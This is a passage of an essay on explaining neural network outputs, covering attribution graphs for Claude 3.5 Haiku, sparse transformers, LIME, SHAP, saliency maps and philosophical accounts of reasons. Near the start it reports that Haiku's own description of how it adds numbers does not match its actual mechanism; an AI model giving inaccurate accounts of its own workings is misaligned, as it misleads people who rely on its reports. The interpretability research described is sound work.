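*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies transcoders to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Asking the model would not settle this. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Haiku's description of how it adds two numbers does not match how it actually adds them.

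Lindsey and colleagues therefore built an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to the answer and by how much. They first replaced Haiku's ordinary units with the transcoder's 30 million features. The resulting substitute is a rough copy. When Ameisen and colleagues tested the method on a smaller model, using varied prompts but excluding the easiest, the substitute's top prediction for the next word matched the original's on only half of them. For each prompt they studied, Lindsey and colleagues therefore added correction terms, called error nodes. They also copied the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, from Haiku's own run on the prompt. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that one prompt.

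They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activity by the weight between them. In the same way, h2 in the loan network had the value 3 and a weight of −1, so it contributed −3 to the score. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these contributions. A pruning program typically removes nine tenths of the features and error nodes, which loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounted for. Finally, a researcher reads through the remaining features, often hundreds of them, and groups those with related meanings.

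In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", because it makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group both raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so Haiku seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two steps.

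The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's claims on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku no longer answered with a capital. They then found the features for California by running the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they activated those features on the original Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

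Replacing Texas with California is much better evidence than Jonas and Kording's experiments disabling transistors. A game can fail to start for many reasons, so we learn little from its failure about what the disabled transistor did. Ameisen and colleagues predicted that the language model would name the capital of California, and it did. Random damage would be very unlikely to produce that answer. The result does owe a little to their choices, since they say they usually try interventions at several layers and keep the one with the largest effect. Swapping in places that are not American states also worked, but some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

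Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since found a very similar circuit in another company's model, Llama 3.1 8B, without using a dictionary. They traced the Dallas question through the model's own units and found 257 that mattered. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single unit changed the model's first choice from the capital to the state.

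This fits poorly with the usual account of superposition. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier researchers measured the units' activity at the wrong point, after the network had mixed it together, and estimated each unit's contribution less accurately. With both problems corrected, circuits made of units were about as small as circuits made of dictionary features. Some units still don't fit their groups neatly, though. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group that produces "Austin" responds to words ending in "un".

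### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and even in those cases they believe they have captured only a small fraction of what the model does. The figure of a quarter depends on which prompts the team thought worth trying, so it is not an estimate for Haiku's outputs in general.

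One cause of failure is that the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answered B. The graph linked the answer to a feature that is active just after the letter B, but did not show how the model had singled out 1945, because that selection happens through attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses this gap with a method that looks for the signals that make the model attend to one word rather than another.

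Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. In other cases, the cause is that a feature was inactive, and the graphs leave out inactive features by default. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally on, and a familiar name turns them off. If the model invents a fact about someone it knows only by name, the explanation has to include that these features were off.

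The labels are also less precise than they look. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. A label such as "say 'during'" covers many narrower features, and a researcher decides which to group together. Although the substitute matches Haiku's output on the prompt, it may compute that output differently. When the team disturbed both in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

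Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. In 2026, researchers began using language models for this work. *ADAG* (2026), from the team that traced the Dallas question through Llama's units, groups the parts of a circuit and describes each group automatically, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling of features. A language model can produce a plausible but wrong label as easily as a person can, so these descriptions need the same intervention tests as human-written ones.

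### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python programs. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in the sparsest networks only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

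Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance, replacing each removed part's activity with its average value. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. When they deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on that circuit's task dropped severely.

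One task is to close a quoted string in Python with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, which shows where the quotation began. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, an attention layer uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

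A more revealing circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In Python, a list inside another list needs two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages these detections over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 20 fragments of text give an average of 0.1, but among 200 fragments they give only 0.01, which is less than a single opening bracket gives in a short list. When they tested the complete network on long nested lists, it closed them with only one bracket. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

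This is the kind of test Lindsay asked for. The prediction about long lists came from knowing the network's procedure, and a researcher who had seen only its correct answers would have had little reason to make it.

These tasks are very simple, though, and Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because the circuits looked simple. Interpreting each one still took about a day. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading language model this way. Gao and colleagues have begun to train sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two, hoping to use the sparse networks to interpret the ordinary ones. They concede that more capable models may carry out complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is what Marr feared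 in his Type 2 cases.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether individual weights in sparse networks can be interpreted. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

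About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the OpenAI network passed the test reliably. In a second sparse network, trained on simple stories, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary network of the same design and 0.4% in another ordinary network. Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the sampled nonzero weights in the best case had no short rule that passed reliably. The test required a single rule to cover everything a weight does, so some of these weights may have failed because they do several understandable jobs in different circuits.

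### What philosophers say a mechanism explains

Williams and colleagues place this research in a tradition that philosophers developed for biology and neuroscience. In this tradition, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. Describing the mechanism behind a regularity shows how it comes about and what someone would have to change to alter it, which recording the regularity alone does not.

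The bracket circuit provides a full causal explanation. It shows both what produced an output and what would have changed it, while the transcript of the loan applicant's calculation showed only the first and the clerk's trials with different incomes showed only the second. The circuit's explanation also covers lists that nobody has tried yet.

Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that looking inside a network competes with studying its behaviour. Researchers need to study behaviour to decide what to explain, and unusual errors can reveal which procedure a network is using, as the long lists did. Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's surface. Similarly, a researcher can treat Haiku's move from Dallas to Texas as one step or break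 it down into many features. Williams and colleagues think the right level depends on what the explanation is for. They also doubt that a network has one true breakdown into parts, and this question has become more pressing since researchers found rival circuits for the same network.

They also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the pattern of activity inside the network, from its content, which is what the pattern represents. The word "feature" tends to blur the two. Researchers intervene on the vehicle, while a label such as "Texas" describes the content. Philosophers disagree about whether a vehicle gets its content from the inputs that activate it, the outputs it leads to, or something else. For example, one of Haiku's Texas features is active mainly on text about law and government in Texas, so a researcher who goes by inputs alone might label it "Texan law". In the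 Dallas prompt, the feature helps produce the name of a capital, and the legal part of its meaning does not seem to matter.

Several labels can fit the same sample passages, so labelling a feature from them runs into the problem Quine raised with "gavagai". Interventions narrow the possibilities. If replacing the "Texas" pattern with the "California" pattern changes the answer to "Sacramento", the pattern must at least function as a state in that sentence. That may be all a causal explanation requires, even if it doesn't settle exactly what the pattern represents.

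### What a perfect circuit would provide

If tools improve until researchers can find a complete and accurate circuit for any output, people will have much better evidence about when to rely on a network. If Haiku reaches "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas, it will probably also answer correctly for Texan cities that its training text never mentioned next to the word "capital". If it had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, we would have no reason to expect this. A programmer who knows the bracket circuit will check long lists by hand. Anthropic hopes that seeing a model's mechanisms will let people check whether it is aligned with human values and deserves their trust, and circuits could well supply some of the evidence.

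The standard for a right answer has to come from outside the mechanism. Python requires two closing brackets for a nested list, and the bracket circuit works as it always does even when it breaks that rule. Haiku produced "Sacramento" by the same steps as "Austin", with California in place of Texas. "Austin" is correct because Austin is the capital of Texas, which is true whatever any circuit does.

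Researchers understand the clock network about as well as any, but knowing its mechanism isn't enough to determine whether its answers are right. On a 12-hour clock, its method turns 8 + 7 into 3. That is correct if someone wants to know when a seven-hour shift starting at 8 o'clock will end, but wrong if they are adding 7 eggs to 8.

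## The view that a simpler model can stand in for the network

Finding the circuit behind one short prompt can take a specialist several hours, which is too slow for a bank that may refuse hundreds of applicants in a day. Many researchers therefore look for a much simpler model that can stand in for the network. Some keep the network and fit a simple approximation to its behaviour afterwards, which provides a post hoc explanation of each output. Others would use an interpretable model from the start, at least for important decisions.

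### A straight line near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a post hoc method called LIME, which needs no access to a model's weights. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. Copies close to the original count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

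L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = the sum over all copies z of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the network, so L measures how badly g approximates it. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original input. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the complexity of g, for example with the number of inputs it uses. When Ribeiro and colleagues explain how a model classifies a text, g's inputs record only whether each word is present. For the loan network, it is easier to use income and debt directly as g's inputs.

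The refused applicant has an income of 1, a debt of 2 and a score of −2.5. A copy of her with an income of 1.1 scores −2.4, and one with a debt of 2.1 scores −2.7. All the copies near her fit one line exactly:

score = income − 2 · debt + 0.5

Each extra unit of income adds 1 point, and each extra unit of debt subtracts 2. If she uses this line to work out how to get the loan, she will conclude that she must cut her debt below 0.75 or raise her income above 3.5, but the network's real thresholds are 0.875 and 2.5. The line is exact only while her income does not exceed her debt. Once her debt falls below 1, the hidden unit h1 switches on, and each further unit of debt she repays adds 4 points instead of 2.

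These errors would only cause the applicant some unnecessary effort, but the same method can also mislead people in the other direction. Near an approved applicant with an income of 1 and no debt, the line is 2 · income − 2 · debt + 0.5. By this line, she could borrow up to 1.25 and still qualify, but the network would refuse her at 0.875.

Babic and colleagues object to LIME partly for this reason. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so an explanation that fits one applicant will not fit the next. They call the result a rationalisation. The explanation can also vary for the same applicant. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME chooses its altered copies at random, which adds uncertainty to its results.

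LIME has still exposed faults that ordinary testing missed. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on new messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The researchers could tell, without knowing the exact weights, that the classifier would fail elsewhere.

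### Sharing out a difference between two applicants

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, a method that divides up the difference between two outputs using a formula the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Babic and colleagues illustrate the formula with a taxi ride. Alice has a better customer rating than Bob, so the fare starts at $10 if she calls the taxi and $15 if he does. With both on board, it is $20. Alice therefore adds $10 if she comes first and $5 if she joins Bob, so her fair share is the average, $7.50. Bob pays the other $12.50.

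In a model, the inputs take the place of the passengers. The share of input i is

φ_i = the sum over every set S of the other inputs of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in the set S, and f(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always ½.

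The loan network cannot run with the debt left blank, so a program has to fill in a value. Suppose it uses the values of the approved applicant with an income of 1 and no debt, whose score is 2.5. The refused applicant scored 5 points less. Replacing the approved applicant's income with hers changes nothing, because the two incomes are the same. Replacing the debt lowers the score by 5, whichever input is replaced first. The program therefore attributes the whole difference of −5 to debt and 0 to income.

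Suppose the program borrows from an approved applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2, whose score is 1.5. This time both applicants have the same debt, so income gets the whole difference of −4 and debt gets 0.

Both answers are correct. The first explains why the bank refused her and not someone who earns the same, and the second explains why it refused her and not someone who owes the same. But an applicant who receives only one, perhaps in a legal notice, could easily think the other input did not matter.

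The averaging matters when two applicants differ in both income and debt. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 scores 4.5, 7 points more than the refused applicant.

- Changing the income to 1 first lowers the score by 5, and changing the debt to 2 then lowers it by 2.
- Changing the debt first lowers the score by 3, and changing the income then lowers it by 4.

Income's share is the average of −5 and −4, which is −4.5, and debt's is −2.5. Most users of SHAP compare a person with the average of many others in the data, so a bank with different customers would get different numbers from the same network. If a bank's only other customers were the two approved applicants who each share one input with the refused applicant, income would get −2 and debt −2.5.

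Lundberg and Lee defend the formula by proving that it is the only one of its kind with three attractive properties. The shares and the starting value add up to the model's output. A missing input gets no share. If someone alters the model so that an input always contributes at least as much as before, its share does not fall. This is a good argument for dividing a given difference in Shapley's way, but it doesn't show which difference the applicant should care about.

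### Saliency maps from networks that have learned nothing

A common post hoc explanation for image classifiers is a saliency map, a picture meant to highlight the pixels that mattered. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score, so it gives every pixel a slope, like the +1 for income and −2 for debt.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and made new maps after each step. The simple slope maps and the GradCAM maps changed a great deal. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random.

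Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks could memorise the labels of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as a believable explanation would. An edge detector, which traces outlines and involves no training, produces strikingly similar pictures, and they suggest that this similarity is why people had trusted such maps.

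Later work found that a method can fail the test on one set of images and pass it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network had learned to name, and its maps for these networks looked different from its maps for a random network.

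Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a network designed to make the role of each image patch readable. The maps changed substantially as the weights became random, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The test cannot show that, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about which pixels mattered, just as a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high still responds to the temperature.

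Even an accurate saliency map does not show how a network uses the parts of the image it highlights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two almost identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

### What the numbers cannot tell an applicant

SHAP values are often used to judge what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The loan network shows that this inference can be wrong. In the comparison with the applicant who earns the same, income got a value of 0, even though a higher income would have secured the loan.

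Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for a comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's number depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients, a popular alternative, both have these properties.

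Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score, and has only the number such a method assigns to income. Let p be her lowest chance, across models, of answering correctly when the score would rise, and q her lowest chance when it would fall. By the theorem, p + q cannot be more than 1. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, because p and q are then both ½.

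Two models with a single input, income, show how this can happen. An applicant with an income of 1 is compared with someone whose income is 3. Under model A, the score climbs steadily from −1 at an income of 1 to 1 at an income of 3. Under model B, it starts at −1, falls to −1.5 at an income of 1.5, and then climbs to 1 at an income of 3. A complete method attributes −2 to income in both cases, the difference between the two people's scores. But a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B. The proof builds pairs like this for any local behaviour a user might ask about. It requires only that the possible models include ones with bends, such as networks built from max(0, z), and that the comparison group includes someone outside the range in question.

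The theorem covers the worst case, and training might rarely produce a model like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested real networks on five tables of data, such as credit applications, and three collections of images. They trained ten networks on each and checked whether the numbers could be used to tell which way to change an input and whether the network was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Simple slopes and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tables, though not reliably. On images, every method performed close to chance.

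These results undermine the practice of reading SHAP values as advice, but the applicant's question can still be answered. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on different inputs, as the clerk did by typing in different incomes. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. This assumes a limit on how sharply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows very quickly when inputs have to change together.

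*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies another problem, which arises when inputs are correlated. Suppose a bank's customers with high incomes also pay high rents. Training might produce a network that relies on income or an equally accurate one that relies on rent. A faithful ranking of the inputs puts income first for one network and rent first for the other, so it is unstable. A ranking that always puts income first is wrong about the network that relies on rent. The only way to avoid both faults is to leave the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The paper proves that no method can avoid all three faults, and a computer has checked the proof.

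This instability may not matter to the refused applicant, since she is asking only about the network the bank used. It is a more serious problem for an economist who hopes to learn from the ranking whether income or rent better predicts repayment.

### Whether a false model can explain

Some critics think post hoc explanations fail for a reason that better methods could not fix. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong," because a simple model that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. A simple model that agrees with the network 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

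Páez argues on philosophical grounds in *Axe the X in XAI* that simplified models of a network are not explanations. Philosophers of science usually hold that an explanation has to be true, and these models are false. He also rejects the true alternative, a full list of the network's weights. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that such a list, together with the input, explains an output in the way that laws and starting conditions explain a physical event, however long the list is. Páez replies that laws are general, while a network's weights describe a single custom-made device, and that nobody can connect the weights with the inputs in a way that makes sense.

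He adds that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different settings would fit the training data about equally well. This seems mistaken, because anyone who has the network's file can look up the weights, even if the training data doesn't determine them.

Rudin's main argument is also narrower than it seems. It works against a simple model offered as a complete copy of the network, but has much less force against a modest claim with stated limits. For example, the loan network does not compute income − 2 · debt + 0.5 for everyone, but for the refused applicant, each extra unit of income does add 1 point until her income equals her debt. That statement about her is true even though it leaves out most of the network.

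Rudin's example of COMPAS is harder to answer. American courts use this commercial tool in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that uses only age and criminal history. If COMPAS ignores race, it could still be unfair, but ProPublica's model would not show how it works.

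Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post hoc methods against the charge of rationalisation. He accepts that LIME's linear model works differently from the network and sometimes disagrees with it, but argues that the same is true of many good scientific models, which scientists make inaccurate on purpose. A physics student who ignores air resistance can still learn why a heavy stone and a light one hit the ground together. Most philosophers who study understanding agree that idealised models can provide a lot of it, so Fleisher concludes that a post hoc model can help people understand a network without matching its outputs perfectly or working in a similar way.

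The comparison is helpful, but the physics student also knows when the idealisation fails and would not use it for a feather. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also defends idealisation in this field while trying to separate it from explanations that deceive. LIME's line would be a reasonable idealisation if the applicant knew it holds only while her income does not exceed her debt. Without that warning, she would believe something false about what she has to do. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. This would help, but a good fit close to the applicant would not reveal a threshold further away.

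Páez's view is fairly close to Fleisher's. He would drop the word "explanation" but keep simplified models of the whole network, such as short lists of rules, if they are "true enough" to give people understanding. For him, a person understands a system if she can use what she knows about it, for instance to predict what it will do next. An advantage of this view is that researchers can test whether people understand a system, and the results he reports are mixed. Alqaraawi and colleagues found in 2020 that saliency maps gave people very limited help in predicting a network's output for new images. In a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, rules helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice but not predict its advice in new situations. Examples of what would have changed the advice did not help with either task.

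### Using a simple model from the start

Páez gives a short list of rules for estimating stroke risk as one example of a useful simplified model. Its makers trained it directly on patients' data rather than deriving it from a network, and it predicted strokes about as well as some much more complicated models. Rudin, one of its makers, thinks people should build interpretable models directly whenever the stakes are high. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation that might be unfaithful to it.

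Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of arrests. She reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The extra factors also give clerks more to type and more chances to make errors. If each factor had an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake.

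Readable models also make it easier to correct the data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that included accounts of cables from the 1890s. The algorithms differed in accuracy by 1% at most, and the larger gains came from reading the models to find and fix problems in the data. Judges could similarly see what a transparent model leaves out and allow for it. COMPAS, for example, doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

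Very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. If the set of good models is large, it may well include a simple one. The loan network has a simple replacement, which grants a loan whenever 3 · income + 0.5 is greater than 4 · debt. For every applicant with a debt of at least 0.5, this rule makes the same decision as the network. It also gives the refused applicant the right thresholds, which LIME's line did not.

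The rule does not explain how the network works, since the rule has no hidden units and gives her a score of −4.5 instead of the network's −2.5. Rudin would not mind, because the bank could throw the network away and use the rule.

Nobody can yet do the same for most systems that work with images or text. Babic and colleagues note that a simple model of equal accuracy can be very hard to find and in some cases may not exist. Finding one is easier when a few quantities account for most of the variation in the data, as income and debt do for the loans. A photograph consists of millions of pixel values, and the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless even if each rule were easy to read. Rudin believes that engineers can build some kinds of interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy. This claim is weaker than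 hers about COMPAS, and it gives little help to someone who wants a readable replacement for a model like Kimi K3.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case for readable models. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The researchers feared that the network had learned this too, along with other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, and decided not to use it on patients.

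The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that made the risk low. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because asthma patients did well in those records too, so the rule made the predictions more accurate.

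Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input and from some pairs of inputs, so a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. It also learned the asthma rule, but this time the doctors could find the rule and remove it without discarding the rest of the model. The graph didn't mark the rule as a mistake, because a lower risk for patients with asthma looks much like a lower risk for patients under 50. The doctors could tell that the asthma rule was the one to remove only because they knew what asthma does to the lungs and how hospitals had treated these patients.

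## The view that a network's outputs can be explained by reasons

The doctors who removed the asthma rule could judge it once they knew that the model treated asthma as a sign of low risk, just as they could have if a colleague had given that rule as her reason for sending a patient home. They did not need to follow every step of the model's calculation. Zerilli thinks people can often judge a deep network's outputs in the same way, if someone can state the network's reasons briefly and accurately. His critics reply that a network has no reasons to state. They disagree partly about what a reason is, a question philosophers have never settled even for people.

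### Reasons as causes and reasons as the point of an act

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person's reason for an action is also its cause. If someone flips a switch to light a room, her reason is that she wants the room lit and believes flipping the switch will light it. This desire and belief show what she saw in the action, and they also cause it. Davidson thought the word "because" makes no sense without this causal link. Suppose a manager who wants to save money dismisses an employee he dislikes. He knows the dismissal will save money, but he may have acted purely out of dislike. If so, on Davidson's view, saving money was a reason he had but not the reason he acted on, because it didn't cause the dismissal.

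Davidson was arguing against followers of Wittgenstein, who thought that giving a reason makes sense of an act without naming a cause. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known version of this view in *Intention* (1957). She described a man who, when asked why he is moving his arm up and down, answers that he is working a pump, and when asked why he is doing that, answers that he is sending poisoned water to the people in a house. Each answer describes the same movement more broadly, in terms of what he is trying to do. The answers must also end in something a listener can see as worth wanting. Anscombe imagined a man who wants a saucer of mud and cannot say what would be good about having it. A brain scan might show what caused his wish, but we still wouldn't understand it. *Reason explanation* (2004) similarly treats explanations by reasons as answers to a person's why-questions, rather than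 as applications of a tacit psychological theory.

Philosophers also disagree about whether reasons are in the mind. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes an example from Maria Alvarez, in which John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal helps explain the punch, but what he holds against Peter is the betrayal itself, a fact about Peter. Freitag disagrees in *Reasons and ‘because’*. In his view, someone who gives a reason with "because" is expressing a belief, and that belief is the reason.

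On any of these accounts, an agent who acts for a reason takes something to count in favour of the act, as John takes the betrayal to call for a punch. A network contains causes, but it is much less clear that anything in it takes one thing to count in favour of another.

### The chess computer

Daniel Dennett's approach, which Zerilli adopts, largely avoids this difficulty. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. From the physical stance, a person uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, she relies on what the thing's parts are for. A diagram of a chainsaw's moving parts, for example, is more useful for predicting what it will do than a theory of its atoms. From the intentional stance, she expects the thing to do what a rational agent with its beliefs and desires ought to do.

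Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. In a typical position it has perhaps 20 or 30 legal moves. An opponent who assumes that it knows the rules, can see the board and wants to win can rank those moves and expect it to play one of the best four or so. In theory she could predict better by tracing the program's millions of lines of code, or the electrons in its circuits, but the game would be over before she finished. Dennett counted anything that people can usefully predict by assuming it has beliefs and desires as an intentional system, and he thought there was no further question of whether its beliefs are literal or metaphorical.

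Zerilli applies this idea to automated decisions. He notes that courts and banks use networks for jobs that people once did. When a town council bans tall buildings, it explains that it wants to protect nearby recreation areas and believes the ban is necessary. Nobody asks for scans of the councillors' brains, although a brain is at least as hard to follow as a network. Zerilli thinks that if this kind of explanation is good enough for judging the council's decision, it should be good enough for judging a network's, unless there is a special reason to ask for more.

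Zerilli then argues that there is good reason to use such explanations, beyond people being used to them. They are short enough to understand, and they help people predict further decisions, which is some evidence that the factors they mention mattered. He thinks an explanation needs both features. Someone with a perfect simulation of a network could predict all its outputs without knowing why it gave them.

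Explaining a network's outputs by reasons requires something in the network that can play the part of beliefs and desires. Zerilli's example is a network that takes 80 facts about a prisoner and classifies him as likely or unlikely to reoffend. Those facts serve as its beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalisations it learned in training serve as its background beliefs. One might be that an offender over 21 whose offence scores above 8 for seriousness is high-risk. Someone who knew that the network used only this generalisation could predict that it would rate an 18-year-old with an offence of seriousness 7 as low-risk. The network's desire would be to give scores that match how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Zerilli concedes that this is a rather trivial desire compared with wanting to win at chess.

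Zerilli also offers a real case. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a defendant's age and number of previous convictions could be used to predict who would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS did. Zerilli takes this to show that a very short list of beliefs can predict the tool's scores. But two forecasters can be right equally often and still disagree about many individual people, so the finding doesn't show that the two facts reproduce the tool's scores.

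Zerilli's account works best for a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined with LIME. The classifier told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. In Zerilli's terms, the network believed that snow indicates a wolf, saw snow, and concluded that the picture showed a wolf. Anyone who knows that wolves do not always stand in snow can reject that reason without knowing anything about the network's weights.

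So an explanation of this kind only has to let someone who knows the subject judge whether the output was right. Zerilli accepts that this will sometimes not be enough. Engineers need to know much more when a system breaks down. A reviewer may also learn that a network relied on a strange correlation and have no idea whether to trust it, because nobody knows why the correlation holds.

Zerilli needs a stronger test than accurate prediction. Rudin objected that ProPublica's model of COMPAS might use race when COMPAS used only facts correlated with race. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. Suppose that in one town the ethnic make-up of an applicant's street is perfectly correlated with her debt. Then "the bank refused her because of her debt" and "the bank refused her because of her street's ethnic make-up" predict the same decisions,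 and a court deciding whether the bank broke the law could not use predictive accuracy to choose between them.

The court could learn the answer by having someone run the network on an invented applicant with high debts and a different street. An explanation therefore has to predict what happens in altered cases as well as in ordinary ones. Zerilli may well agree, since he says the factors an explanation cites must have been "in fact operative". But someone who has shown that the factors were operative already has a causal explanation, and it isn't obvious what she adds by calling them beliefs.

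### A manager who disagrees with the system

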